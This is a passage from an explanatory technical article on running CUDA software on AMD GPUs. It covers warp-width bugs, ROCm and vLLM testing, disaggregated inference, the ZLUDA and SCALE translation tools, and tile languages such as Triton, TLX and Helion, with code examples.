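| 3 | 4 | 8 |
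| 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 32 |

The program returns 32 on a 32-thread warp, which is the correct sum. It also returns 32 on a 64-thread wavefront, where the sum should be 64, because threads 0 to 31 exchange values only with one another, as do threads 32 to 63. The program doesn't crash or print a warning, and hipify leaves the 16 unchanged because it treats it as an ordinary number.

The correct loop starts at half the warp's width, so a 64-thread wavefront gets a sixth step with an offset of 32. The llama.cpp developers fixed this in *HIP: Prepare reduction operators for wave 64* by replacing a fixed 16 with `width/2`. CUDA programs also often record which threads are active in a 32-bit mask, with one bit per thread, which is too small for a 64-thread wavefront. Recent versions of ROCm catch some of these errors by refusing to compile certain calls with a 32-bit mask. To find the rest, the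 ENCCS slides advise programmers to search their code for "32".

### A different width in the next generation

AMD's *GPU hardware specifications* list a wavefront of 64 threads for the MI355X, a current data-centre chip. Its successor, the MI455X, uses 32, as NVIDIA's GPUs do. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes several other MI455X features that resemble those of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, including a unit that copies tiles of a matrix into on-chip memory.

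These changes should make CUDA code easier to port, and the faulty sum above would be correct again on an MI455X. But AMD had written its own fast kernels for 64 threads. The MI455X also has a different instruction set and twice as much shared memory per compute unit (AMD's term for an SM), so the best tile sizes change too. AMD has to write and test separate kernels for the two chips, while NVIDIA's Rubin generation has much the same instruction set as the previous one, Blackwell.

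PyTorch's support for the MI455X was far from complete when it arrived in July 2026. Kernels for 32-thread wavefronts were missing, and some of the most important routines for matrix multiplication and attention were switched off or gave errors. By November, ROCm 10.2 included profiling tools and some new hipBLASLt features for the chip.

### SemiAnalysis changes its mind

Shan and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry and uses ROCm every day. In its first article on AMD's software, SemiAnalysis gave AMD a 0% chance of closing the gap with NVIDIA in AI chips. The software was broken then, and SemiAnalysis was reporting more bugs to AMD than anyone else. About six months later, it raised that to a meaningful chance. In July 2026 it wrote that AMD had "a great chance of success", provided AMD could fix the manufacturing problems with its new Helios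 racks and the shortage of machines for its own programmers.

SemiAnalysis makes its money from subscriptions and market models, which gives it a reason to publish strong opinions. It has also advised AMD's management and fixed bugs in software for AMD's chips, so it is partly judging the results of its own advice. But the article names specific tests, code changes and failures, and other programmers can check many of them in public projects.

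AMD had made clear progress on single machines. Better kernels and fixes to vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, made one large model respond up to 18 times faster within 30 days. On another model, MiniMax M3, the MI355X caught up with NVIDIA's B200. AMD (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 became more than 100 times faster in less than a month on InferenceX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs, so the first version ran at less than 1% of the speed the same chip later reached. A customer who wanted to use the model in its first week would have had a very poor e in the break-even formula.

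### Tests that can block a change

Most vLLM contributors probably have NVIDIA chips, and a change that works for them can easily break the program on AMD's. A gating test prevents this by blocking any change that fails it. If AMD's tests don't block changes, its engineers find what broke afterwards and have to fix it while new changes arrive.

AMD wanted its gating tests for vLLM to reach at least 90% of CUDA's coverage by its Advancing AI event in July 2026. It added tests for eight major groups of functions in June but missed the target. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's managers moved computers from the vLLM team to other uses, and the remaining machines were unstable, which delayed the work. They also accuse AMD's managers of advertising how many non-gating tests pass, a much less useful figure. One of AMD's network cards had none of the nightly tests that NVIDIA's cards get in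 llm-d, a project for running language models on Kubernetes, the software that manages most large inference services.

AMD makes the chips, yet its own engineers are short of machines. They told SemiAnalysis that they often had to move between rented clusters. AMD was adding 2,000 MI355X chips for its programmers in July and planned to add another 6,000 GPUs later in the year. Shan and colleagues estimate that even with these, AMD would have less than a tenth of the capacity of the stable clusters NVIDIA keeps for internal development. AI agents that write kernels make the shortage worse, since each agent needs GPUs to test its code. Automatic tests on the MI455X of vLLM and SGLang, a similar serving program, were also due by July, but AMD postponed them to October.

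### Inference across many machines

Shan and colleagues argue that AMD is catching up with NVIDIA on single machines just as NVIDIA's lead shifts to systems of many machines. A language model handles a request in two stages. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Decode produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and depends more on memory speed. Large services increasingly run the two stages on separate machines so that they don't slow each other down, an arrangement called disaggregated inference. The prefill machine has to send its intermediate results, the KV cache, to the decode machine. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens to DeepSeek-R1, the cache is roughly 290 MB.

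Many large models also contain hundreds of sub-networks called "experts", and each token uses only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 256. Each GPU stores 32 experts if eight GPUs share them, but only four if 64 do, which leaves more memory for users' requests. NVIDIA reports that spreading out the experts raised the output of each GPU by up to 2.28 times on a related DeepSeek model. The GPUs then have to exchange data constantly, and a fast kernel helps little if it spends its time waiting for the network.

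According to SemiAnalysis, open-source software for NVIDIA chips had offered both techniques together since early 2024, while AMD's first public instructions for combining them appeared in January 2026. By then, AMD's software supported many individual techniques, including disaggregation, other ways of dividing up the work, and 4-bit arithmetic. Each could work by itself, but the software often broke when a user turned on several at once.

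Some combinations of optimizations worked by July, and AMD was testing a few of them every night. Others still had problems. AMD's engineers left out one setup for the model Kimi after a memory fault, another ran only with a feature for replaying sequences of kernels switched off, and some ran normally but gave wrong answers. Five optimizations that users can turn on or off allow 32 combinations for each model on each chip, so AMD's lack of test machines hurts it most in testing these combinations.

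Speed varied just as much. In InferenceX, AMD's disaggregated setups were often slower than a single machine or only slightly faster. On DeepSeek-R1, however, one of them delivered two to three times as much output at the same response speed. On the MI455X, none of AMD's software could yet spread experts across machines. Five or six engineers do most of the work on MoRI, the AMD library that handles much of the communication between machines.

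### NVIDIA accepts AMD's patches

Disaggregated inference needs software to move the KV cache between machines, and NVIDIA's open-source library for this is NIXL. AMD had been maintaining a modified copy, RIXL. Whenever NVIDIA changed NIXL, AMD's engineers had to port the changes to RIXL.

At NVIDIA's GTC conference in 2025, SemiAnalysis asked whether NVIDIA would help AMD adapt its version of NCCL to a coming redesign, and NVIDIA said no. A year later SemiAnalysis asked the maintainers of NIXL, who had already accepted code for Amazon's Trainium chips, whether they would take AMD's code. They said yes in front of the audience, and SemiAnalysis then put AMD in touch with them.

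Andy Luo of AMD submitted the first patch on 15 May 2026. NVIDIA's reviewers accepted it on 4 June, after several rounds of review and evidence that it did not affect NVIDIA users. AMD support is off unless whoever builds the library switches it on. With a further patch, data moved at 341 gigabits per second between two MI355X machines with AMD's own network cards. At that speed, the 290 MB from the DeepSeek example would take about 7 milliseconds.

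AMD can now share most of this work with NVIDIA and other contributors. NVIDIA also benefits if the whole industry uses its library, which may be why it agreed. But in July, NIXL's automatic tests still did not run on an AMD GPU. AMD had offered to provide one, but until the project adopts it, an NVIDIA engineer could break AMD's support without noticing.

### AMD's own account

AMD is much more confident about its software than SemiAnalysis is. AMD claims that ROCm.AI, a set of tools in ROCm 10 that includes agents for tuning kernels, makes inference 3.3 times faster on average than ROCm 7 on the same hardware, and training 2.4 times faster. According to the footnotes, AMD's own laboratory got these figures by running three models for inference and three for training, each on a machine with eight MI355X chips, and comparing ROCm 7.0 with a preview based on ROCm 7.2.

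Part of the inference gain comes from other software. For one model, AMD compared vLLM 0.16 with vLLM 0.22, and for another, it switched from SGLang to its own serving program. The improvement may be real for AMD's existing customers, but the test did not include an NVIDIA chip or a group of machines working together.

Andrew Dieckmann, who runs AMD's data-centre GPU business, said before the July event that he hardly ever discusses CUDA with customers any more, according to 快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (2026), a Chinese news report. He argued that AI companies now work with serving frameworks, which handle the hardware, and that AI agents help adapt programs to AMD's chips. The report notes that AMD has an obvious commercial interest in this view, and that buyers spending hundreds of millions of dollars may still prefer what they know works.

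Dieckmann is probably right that many customers no longer write CUDA code. But the frameworks they use instead have fewer gating tests for AMD, and combinations of features work less reliably on its hardware. A customer who ignores CUDA can still choose NVIDIA because new models run properly on its hardware the day they are released.

Large buyers are nevertheless coming to AMD. Microsoft skipped two generations of AMD's chips because of unreliable memory and poor software, but has announced that it will install the MI455X. Anthropic plans to install two gigawatts of AMD chips. Price also matters, at least for OpenAI and Meta, which get terms that smaller customers do not. SemiAnalysis estimates that if the two companies buy enough chips and AMD's share price reaches $600, the shares AMD has promised them could be worth about 105% of what they pay for the chips. That would make r negative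 in the break-even formula, so almost any speed would be good enough.

### Later benchmarks

MLPerf, an industry benchmark with common rules, offers some evidence from outside AMD's marketing, although companies submit results from their own tests. In the version 6.0 round, groups of MI355X machines produced more than a million tokens per second on Llama 2 70B, according to StorageReview. That model fits easily on one MI355X, so the machines could have divided up the requests and worked separately, which is much easier than disaggregated inference.

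In results AMD published in November 2026, the MI455X reached 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1, up to 30% more than NVIDIA's published figure for Vera Rubin (Hart, 2026, *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*). AMD made the comparison itself, using MLPerf's offline scenario, which Principled Technologies describes as a measure of maximum throughput, whereas the server and interactive scenarios also require quick responses. The result is good evidence that AMD can now make its newest chip very fast on a well-known model, but weaker evidence of how the chip would perform in a chatbot service, where thousands of users expect quick answers.

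## ZLUDA and SCALE, which run or compile CUDA programs without rewriting them

A team that converts its program to HIP often has to maintain two versions afterwards, and hipify can't convert a finished program without its source code. ZLUDA and SCALE leave the CUDA program unchanged. ZLUDA is an open-source translation layer that runs compiled CUDA programs on AMD graphics cards. SCALE, a compiler from the small British company Spectral Compute, turns CUDA source code into programs for AMD chips.

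### How ZLUDA takes the driver's place

When a compiled CUDA program reserves memory or launches a kernel, the request goes to NVIDIA's driver library, a file called `nvcuda.dll` on Windows and `libcuda.so` on Linux. ZLUDA supplies a file with the same name and functions, which receives these requests instead. On Linux, the user starts the program with ZLUDA's folder first in the list of places where the system looks for libraries. On Windows, a launcher loads ZLUDA's file into the program, according to ZLUDA's *Quick start*.

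AMD's chips cannot run the NVIDIA machine code in the program file, so ZLUDA reads the copy of the PTX that normally comes with it. ZLUDA translates the PTX into the intermediate language of LLVM and passes the result to AMD's driver, which compiles it for the card in the machine. In the vector addition kernel from the first section, the addition itself goes through these forms:

| Stage | Instruction |
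|---|---|
| PTX | `add.f32 %f3, %f1, %f2` |
| LLVM | `%sum = fadd float %a, %b` |
| AMD machine code | `v_add_f32 v3, v1, v2` |

ZLUDA saves the machine code on disk, so only the first start is slow. When the program launches the kernel, ZLUDA passes the launch on to HIP.

ZLUDA handles calls to NVIDIA's libraries more directly, by replacing each library it supports with one that calls AMD's equivalent, such as rocBLAS for cuBLAS or MIOpen for cuDNN. A matrix multiplication requested through cuBLAS therefore runs on a kernel that AMD tuned for its own chips.

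ZLUDA can't run a program if the developer left out the PTX. The notes that came with ZLUDA in 2024 list the graphics benchmarks Cinebench and OctaneBench as unable to run for this reason. The standard PyTorch download also contained no PTX, so users had to build a special copy to try it on ZLUDA.

### Behaviour that NVIDIA does not document

NVIDIA's driver has undocumented functions, which ZLUDA's developers call the "Dark API", and even very simple programs depend on them. *Quick start* includes a log of the driver calls from a program that only adds 1 and 2, and several of those calls go to an undocumented function for storing data. ZLUDA's logging tool also runs on NVIDIA cards, so the developers can record the calls a program makes and whether NVIDIA's driver reports success.

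PTX's official grammar fixes the order of the words in an instruction, so `ld.global.cs` is a correct way to load a number and `ld.cs.global` is not. NVIDIA's compiler accepts both. ZLUDA's compiler rejected the wrong order, so its developer, Andrzej Janik, had to add an exception for each program that used it. A load can have five such words, which allows up to 120 orders, and Janik eventually replaced the part of the compiler that reads PTX. Most of the misordered PTX came from NVIDIA's own libraries, according to ZLUDA (2024).

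Rounding took even more work. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 0.0000001 gives about 1.00000012 if the chip rounds to the nearest number it can store, and exactly 1 if it rounds towards zero. Every floating-point instruction on an NVIDIA GPU can specify its own rounding, whereas an AMD GPU has a setting that applies to all instructions until the program changes it. The GPUs differ in the same way in how they control the handling of extremely small numbers, which a chip can either calculate properly or treat as zero.

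Changing the setting before every instruction would be slow. AMD's own HIP function for adding with rounding towards zero had the same problem when Janik examined it, because each use compiled to a function call that changed the setting twice. ZLUDA instead traces every path through the program to find where the setting must change. This is complicated, so Janik used an integer programming solver, a general tool for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices. One error remained, which Janik considers rare. If a program does the same calculation twice with different settings, LLVM may treat the second as a duplicate and reuse the first answer.

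AMD has also caused problems for ZLUDA. In ROCm 6.4, it renumbered the operations in a library that compiles GPU code. When ZLUDA called one operation, the library ran another, such as linking files instead of compiling them, without reporting an error. On Windows, the library kept its old version number even though it used the new operation numbers.

### Intel, AMD and an unnamed backer

Janik started ZLUDA in 2020 for Intel's GPUs. According to the 2024 notes, Intel, where Janik worked, evaluated the project privately in 2021 and decided there was no business case for running CUDA programs on its GPUs. Janik left and signed a development contract with AMD in early 2022. Two years later, AMD came to the same conclusion about its own GPUs. Both companies may have worried that their sales would depend on an interface NVIDIA controls.

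The contract allowed Janik to publish the code if AMD did not want it, and he did so in February 2024. By then ZLUDA could run the 3D program Blender and several scientific simulations. In August AMD asked him to take the code down. According to Janik's statement in Tom's Hardware's *AMD asks developer to take down open source ZLUDA*, AMD had approved the release by email, but its lawyers now considered the email not legally binding. He also said he had heard nothing from NVIDIA. He went back to the code from before the AMD contract, losing two years of paid work.

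In October 2024 he announced a new commercial backer, which he did not name. He planned to restore ZLUDA to roughly its old level within a year and focus on machine learning, because demand there was much higher than in professional graphics. He also planned to drop support for AMD's data-centre chips, whose 64-thread wavefronts had always caused problems. Excluding those chips from the start seems inconsistent with the guess in Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release* that the backer was an AI company that wanted to run CUDA programs on them.

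### From call 552 to llama.cpp

The rebuilt ZLUDA ran its first complete application, the benchmark Geekbench 5, in December 2024. The next goal was llm.c, a small program that trains the language model GPT-2 without PyTorch. Its test makes 8,186 CUDA calls to 44 functions, so how far it gets before failing is a useful measure of progress. In July 2025, ZLUDA (2025) reported that the test had until recently failed at the first call and now failed at the 552nd. A second full-time developer, Violet, had joined less than a month before and done most of this work.

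By then, ZLUDA had 16 of the 44 functions (36%), but the test got through less than 7% of its calls. A program stops at the first missing function it needs, so the percentage of functions covered is a poor predictor of whether a particular program will run.

In 2024, llama.cpp ran much more slowly through ZLUDA than in its HIP version. According to ZLUDA's current documentation, which gives no figures, it now runs at native speed if the user compiles it for a suitable generation of NVIDIA chip and enables cuBLAS. Compiling it requires the source code, so this does not quite fulfil ZLUDA's promise to run unmodified programs.

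ZLUDA version 6 came out on 29 June 2026. Its listed changes include support for CUDA 13.1 and ROCm 7, some functions that vLLM needs, and a first part of cuSPARSE. By then the commercial funding had ended, and Janik is again working on ZLUDA at weekends. His new priority is "what I find most entertaining", according to HotHardware's *ZLUDA Lets AMD Radeon GPUs Run NVIDIA PhysX Games*. ZLUDA (2026) prominently features PhysX, NVIDIA's system for simulating physics in games. The HotHardware article reports that running PhysX through ZLUDA raised the frame rate of the 2010 game Mafia II from 26.2 to 80.2 frames per second on a Radeon RX 9070 XT.

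### PyTorch on ZLUDA in 2026

PyTorch was the funded project's top priority, and Janik aimed to have it running by the end of 2025 but missed that date. Version 6 still added pieces that PyTorch required, and in September 2026 ZLUDA's *Quick start* still warned users that it would probably not work with their application.

Parts of PyTorch do run under ZLUDA. 凤凰网's *NVIDIA护城河被撬开！AMD显卡Windows上成功跑通CUDA* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how an independent developer called Speedstu used ZLUDA with LibTorch, the C++ version of PyTorch, on a Radeon RX 9060 XT. Speedstu trained a small network of a type used to play games, with 2.2 million parameters, at a median of 13,278 steps per second. The test did not include an NVIDIA card, so it shows that the program ran but not how its speed compares with that on NVIDIA hardware. Throughput rose a great deal when Speedstu later rewrote the program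 without LibTorch and ZLUDA, but because the rewrite removed both at once, it is unclear how much of the slowdown came from ZLUDA.

Speedstu could not get cuDNN, NCCL or TensorRT (NVIDIA's library for fast inference) to load. cuDNN probably failed because Speedstu used AMD's official Windows package, which lacks MIOpen. According to ZLUDA's documentation, PyTorch will not work with that package. Users who want machine learning have to install one of AMD's nightly builds, which AMD does not guarantee to be stable. The lack of NCCL matters less on a single gaming card, but it rules out ordinary training on several GPUs.

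Most people with AMD cards no longer need ZLUDA to run PyTorch, since AMD now supports its own version of PyTorch on Windows for recent gaming cards. ZLUDA is more useful for CUDA-only programs that their developers will never port.

### How SCALE compiles CUDA

SCALE starts one stage earlier, from the source code. Its compiler replaces NVIDIA's `nvcc`, with the same name and commands, but can produce machine code for AMD chips. SCALE's engineers based the compiler on Clang, LLVM's C++ compiler, and wrote their own versions of CUDA's runtime and driver functions. They did this without any NVIDIA tools, according to Spectral Compute's *Unpacking SCALE* (2024). SCALE relies on AMD's versions of several mathematical libraries. Pavlidakis's *SCALE a Cross Vendor extension of the CUDA Programming Model for GPUs* gives the example of `cublasCreate`, which SCALE maps to `rocblas_create_handle`.

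SCALE can also compile the PTX instructions that CUDA programmers sometimes write directly into a kernel, which hipify leaves unchanged. It translates them into LLVM's intermediate language and compiles them with the surrounding code. SCALE's *Ahead-Of-Time Compilation of CUDA for HPC platforms* (2026) gives the example of NVIDIA's `lop3`, which combines three numbers bit by bit using any logical rule the programmer chooses. For the rule in the example, SCALE replaces `lop3` with two ordinary AMD instructions.

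The language also keeps changing, because CUDA C++ has no standard apart from what nvcc accepts. For instance, nvcc accepts code that changes a constant if the code is in a template the program never uses. Programmers do not notice such mistakes, so SCALE has to accept them too. SCALE's *What's new* (2026) lists many such discoveries. NVIDIA does not document which operations turn very small numbers into zero before calculating and which do it afterwards. Some instructions behaved differently from the manual, and SCALE's developers copied the actual behaviour.

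For chips with 64-thread wavefronts, SCALE can treat each wavefront as two 32-thread warps, which suits programs that hard-code a warp size of 32. Programmers can instead use the chip's real width and get warnings about suspicious code, such as a mask that covers only half the threads.

SCALE's compiler also tries to optimise code for AMD's hardware. The function `__shfl_xor`, which lets threads exchange values, can run in several ways on an AMD chip. The most general method is slow because it sends the data through the shared-memory hardware. Direct wiring handles certain fixed patterns with almost no overhead. SCALE recognises those patterns in the CUDA code and uses the wiring, so the programmer does not have to write a separate AMD version.

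### Coverage, speed and licence

In April 2026 SCALE's developers gave these figures for how much of CUDA they covered:

| Part of CUDA | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Runtime functions (CUDA 13) | 90% |
| Driver functions | 70% |
| Mathematical functions for kernels | 95% |
| cuSOLVER (equations) and cuSPARSE | 75% |
| cuBLAS, cuFFT and cuRAND (random numbers) | 100% |

cuDNN and NCCL are not on the list. SCALE's developers also regularly compile and test 23 open-source CUDA projects, which is better evidence than the percentages because a real program shows up missing functions that matter. They include llama.cpp, the molecular simulator GROMACS and CUTLASS, NVIDIA's building blocks for matrix multiplication.

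In June 2026, SCALE's website still listed PyTorch as unsupported, next to an estimate that support would arrive early in the second quarter. Support for the low-precision arithmetic that makes large language models cheaper to run was also incomplete. The February release recognised 8-, 6- and 4-bit floating-point numbers in PTX but did not yet support the corresponding matrix-multiplication instructions.

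Spectral Compute advertises programs that run 5.94 times faster than with HIP on AMD GPUs, and at native speed on NVIDIA's. A gain that large is very unlikely to be typical of AI work, because SCALE and HIP both use LLVM and can both call rocBLAS for matrix multiplication, which takes much of the time. SCALE's release notes report a more modest gain for GROMACS, which seemed to run "somewhat better" than the HIP version on one AMD chip, the MI210. A better compiler could make a large difference to programs with many hand-written kernels, but a buyer would have to test each program.

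Research and other non-commercial use of SCALE is free, while companies need a paid licence. Since version 1.5.0, released in November 2025, the free edition has covered every AMD chip that SCALE supports, including the MI355X. Before that, Spectral Compute limited support for several data-centre chips to paying customers.

### Binary or source

Someone who bought a closed-source CUDA program can try running it with ZLUDA but cannot use SCALE, which needs the source code. An AI company has the source code for its own kernels and probably wants to use data-centre chips, which ZLUDA does not support, so SCALE is the realistic choice. Unlike SCALE, ZLUDA works on files that NVIDIA's compiler produced, and NVIDIA's licence restricts translating them for other makers' chips.

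SCALE's developers argue that ZLUDA cannot match native CUDA's speed, and TechSpot repeats the general point that working from compiled programs can hurt performance. The llama.cpp result suggests that the loss need not be large. ZLUDA's kernels also go through LLVM's optimiser, and AMD's libraries do much of the arithmetic.

Both approaches also limit speed through the NVIDIA version they target. SCALE presents AMD's chips to programs as version 8.6 by default, because many programs fail when given an AMD model name, and ZLUDA recommends compiling llama.cpp for 8.6. That version covers gaming and workstation cards of NVIDIA's Ampere generation, so a program with faster kernels for newer NVIDIA chips will usually run its older ones. Those kernels use tile sizes that suited Ampere, so someone still has to tune the important ones for AMD.

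Users of both tools depend on very few people to maintain them. If Janik loses interest in ZLUDA, others can continue it because the code is open, but they would have to learn years of undocumented detail. SCALE's customers depend on one small company, although their own source code would still compile for NVIDIA's chips if the company closed.

Both projects also have to keep up with NVIDIA's changes. SCALE replaces NVIDIA's runtime as well as the driver, so it avoids many of the hidden calls that ZLUDA must handle, but it needs new work whenever NVIDIA extends the language or the libraries. Old software is easier for ZLUDA's developers to support. A game from 2010 will always make the same calls, so a fix for it can last. AI developers keep releasing new kernels, often for the newest NVIDIA hardware, and each one may need something that neither ZLUDA nor SCALE supports yet.

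## Triton and other languages that program in tiles

Hipify, ZLUDA and SCALE start from a CUDA kernel, which describes the work of a single thread. A fast CUDA kernel therefore contains details of NVIDIA's chips, such as 32-thread warps and tile sizes that suit one generation's memory. Triton, a language embedded in Python, keeps many of these details out of the source code. Programmers describe operations on blocks of data, called tiles. The compiler divides each tile among threads, moves data into on-chip memory and uses the chip's matrix units where it can. Philippe Tillet and colleagues introduced Triton in 2019. Tillet then joined OpenAI, which released version 1.0 as open source in 2021.

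### A softmax kernel

Language models use softmax constantly. It turns a row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Kernels first subtract the largest score, which doesn't change the result but keeps the powers from growing too large to store. The row 1, 2, 3 becomes −2, −1, 0. The powers are 0.135, 0.368 and 1, which add up to 1.503, so the result is 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. In Triton:

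```
@triton.jit
def softmax(x_ptr, out_ptr, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    row = tl.program_id(0)
    cols = tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    inside = cols < n
    x = tl.load(x_ptr + row * n + cols, mask=inside,
                other=-float("inf"))
    e = tl.exp(x - tl.max(x, axis=0))
    tl.store(out_ptr + row * n + cols, e / tl.sum(e, axis=0),
             mask=inside)

softmax[(rows,)](x, out, n, BLOCK=1024)
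```

The last line starts one copy of the program for each row. `cols` is a tile that contains all the numbers from 0 to 1,023, whereas `i` in the CUDA examples was a single number that differed from thread to thread. Tile sizes must be powers of two, so if a row has 1,000 scores, the mask switches off the last 24 positions. These load as minus infinity, and e to that power is 0, so they affect neither the maximum nor the sum.

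The kernel contains no thread-level code. In HIP, the equivalent of `tl.sum` would be a loop of exchanges between threads, like the one that returned 32 instead of 64 on AMD's wider wavefronts. Triton's compiler generates that loop for the target chip's warp width, so the programmer can't get the width wrong.

### From Python to machine code

Triton's compiler uses MLIR, an open framework for converting a program step by step from an abstract form to a concrete one. Guan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TLX*, describe the two main forms. The first, TTIR, contains tiles but no threads. In the second, TTGIR, each tile also has a layout that assigns its numbers to threads. With Triton's default of four warps, the row above goes through these forms:

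| Form | NVIDIA | AMD, with 64-thread wavefronts |
|---|---|---|
| TTIR | a tile of 1,024 numbers | a tile of 1,024 numbers |
| TTGIR | 128 threads with 8 numbers each | 256 threads with 4 numbers each |
| LLVM | instructions for one NVIDIA thread | instructions for one AMD thread |
| Last step | PTX, which NVIDIA's ptxas turns into machine code | machine code, directly from LLVM |

Matrix multiplication is much harder to compile. The programmer writes `tl.dot(a, b)` on any chip, but the compiler has to handle it differently for each NVIDIA generation described here, and in other ways for AMD. On NVIDIA's Ampere generation, one warp of 32 threads carries out each matrix instruction. On Hopper, the next data-centre generation, a group of 128 threads carries it out, and on Blackwell, two blocks can share one instruction.

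### Triton without writing Triton

Most people who run Triton kernels have never written one, because PyTorch generates the kernels for them. PyTorch normally launches a separate kernel for each operation, so `torch.relu(x * 2 + 1)` reads the whole array from global memory and writes it back three times. If the user adds `torch.compile`, PyTorch records the operations, and a component called Inductor combines them into one kernel that reads and writes the array once. Inductor outputs Triton code, according to PyTorch's *Portable Paged Attention in Helion*. On a PyTorch build for AMD chips, the same Python line produces AMD machine code.

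The serving program vLLM uses `torch.compile` for its simpler layers, such as normalisation. Attention, which often takes the most time, has separately written kernels.

### One attention kernel for two vendors

A language model uses attention to relate each token to the others. Attention multiplies two matrices to get a score for every pair of tokens, applies softmax to each row of scores, and multiplies the result by a third matrix. FlashAttention does all of this in one kernel, tile by tile, so it never writes the full matrix of scores to global memory. The library has more than 70,000 lines of code, mostly CUDA.

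Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel*, wrote an attention kernel for vLLM entirely in Triton. They timed Llama 3.1 8B on an NVIDIA H100, answering 500-token prompts one at a time. Their first version reached 19.7% of the performance of FlashAttention-3, the version for Hopper chips. Loading data once for several tokens and parts of the model raised this to 49%. They then divided long sequences among more programs, and fixed the number of programs so that vLLM could record all the kernel launches once and replay them. The final version reached 98.6 to 105.9% of FlashAttention-3's performance.

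The same source code runs on AMD's MI300, where the last round of changes made it up to 1.99 times faster. The team found no competitive AMD kernel to compare it with, so it is unknown how close the code comes to the chip's maximum performance. vLLM adopted the kernel as its default for attention on AMD GPUs.

But the two chips use different settings. The tile sizes depend on the length of the prompt and whether the GPU comes from NVIDIA or AMD. Triton can search for good settings by timing many versions of a kernel, but a thorough search for an earlier attention kernel took nearly 24 hours per type of GPU. Ringlein and colleagues therefore searched in advance and reduced the results to a few if-else rules. These rules made some short prompts run up to 9.8 times faster on the H100.

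### Newer chips and wider gaps

The Triton version of PyTorch's FlexAttention, which lets researchers define their own variants of attention, has fallen further behind FlashAttention on successive NVIDIA chips. On Ampere it reached about 90% of FlashAttention-2's performance, according to Colfax Research. On Hopper it reached only about 60% of FlashAttention-3's, and the gap "widened dramatically" on Blackwell, according to a talk summary from the PyTorch Conference (2026).

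Blackwell's matrix units are twice as fast as Hopper's, but it calculates exponentials no faster, so softmax can now limit the speed of attention. *FlashAttention-4*, by Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, calculates that for a tile of 256 by 128 scores, the two matrix multiplications take 2,048 clock cycles on Blackwell, and so do the exponentials for softmax. On Hopper, the multiplications would take 4,096 cycles, so the exponentials, still at 2,048, could easily run in the background. To reduce the delay on Blackwell, FlashAttention-4 calculates some exponentials with the ordinary arithmetic units and reorganises the whole kernel. On a B200, a Blackwell chip, it runs up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version.

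Guan and colleagues call this problem "compiler catch-up". Whenever a chip gains a new mechanism, the compiler's developers have to add support for it, while someone who writes kernels by hand can use it immediately.

*HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that tiles work well on AMD's chips but that the schedules used on NVIDIA's need rethinking. Fast NVIDIA kernels often have some warps fetch data while others multiply. The team, which includes AMD employees, tried this on AMD's MI355X, where the fetching warps occupy registers without doing any arithmetic. A matrix multiplication with four fetching and eight multiplying warps ran at 893 TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). With a larger tile and eight warps that took turns at both jobs, it reached 1,610 TFLOP/s. The team's matrix multiplication kernels were up to three times as fast as Triton's.

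### Gluon and TLX

Triton's developers have responded by giving programmers back some control. Gluon, a lower-level language in the Triton project, uses the same compiler but lets programmers choose layouts, manage on-chip memory and assign jobs to warps. Meta's TLX adds similar controls to ordinary Triton, so programmers can limit them to the parts of a kernel that need them. Guan and colleagues report that a TLX matrix multiplication of about 200 lines came close to PyTorch's own library on an H100 and matched or slightly beat it on AMD's MI350.

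TLX can also compete with the best attention kernels. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) compared a TLX kernel with FlashAttention-4, which Shah had helped to write. Across 24 cases on a B200, the TLX kernel was 7.3% faster on average, although it was 1.5% slower at computing outputs when each token could attend only to earlier ones.

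The TLX kernel differs in its mathematics as well as its scheduling, and Stashuk and colleagues have not measured how much each change contributes to its speed. When a kernel processes a row in tiles, the row's largest score isn't available until every tile has been processed, so the kernel has to rescale its running totals whenever a larger score appears. For attention without masking, the TLX kernel subtracts a fixed number instead of the largest score so far, and it approximates the exponentials. This makes it less accurate. The largest relative error in one of the gradients used for training was 1.5%, against 0.24% for FlashAttention-4. Stashuk and colleagues say the ideas would work in other languages and the result does not make TLX the better one. The result shows that a language built on Triton can reach top speed, but the kernel relies on Blackwell's special memory and paired blocks,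 so it would have to be redesigned to run on AMD GPUs.

### TileLang and Helion

TileLang gives the programmer more control than Triton does. *TileLang* (2025) describes a design that separates the flow of data from scheduling, which covers matters such as parallelism, pipelining and memory layout. The core of a matrix multiplication looks like this:

```
for k in T.Pipelined(T.ceildiv(K, 32), num_stages=3):
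    T.copy(A[by * 128, k * 32], A_tile)
    T.copy(B[k * 32, bx * 128], B_tile)
    T.gemm(A_tile, B_tile, C_tile)
```

The three lines in the loop fetch a tile of each matrix and multiply the tiles. The programmer has already placed `A_tile` and `B_tile` in shared memory and `C_tile` in registers. `T.Pipelined` makes the compiler fetch the next tiles during the current multiplication, and `num_stages` sets how far ahead it fetches. TileLang converts the program into the intermediate language of TVM, an older open-source compiler for machine learning, then generates code for the chip. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has used TileLang for kernels on Chinese chips.

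Helion, which Meta contributed to the Linux Foundation in March 2026, leaves more to the compiler than Triton does. PyTorch's *Helion Documentation* describes it as "PyTorch with tiles". The softmax kernel shrinks to a loop over groups of rows:

```
@helion.kernel()
def softmax(x):
    out = torch.empty_like(x)
    for rows in hl.tile(x.size(0)):
        out[rows, :] = torch.softmax(x[rows, :], dim=1)
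    return out
```

Helion generates hundreds of possible Triton kernels from this, times them on the chip and keeps the fastest, which takes about ten minutes. It works out the memory addresses and mask that the Triton programmer above had to write, and also tries different ways of loading the data. A newer search method uses a language model to suggest settings. According to PyTorch, it found kernels about as fast as those from the standard search while testing roughly a tenth as many versions.

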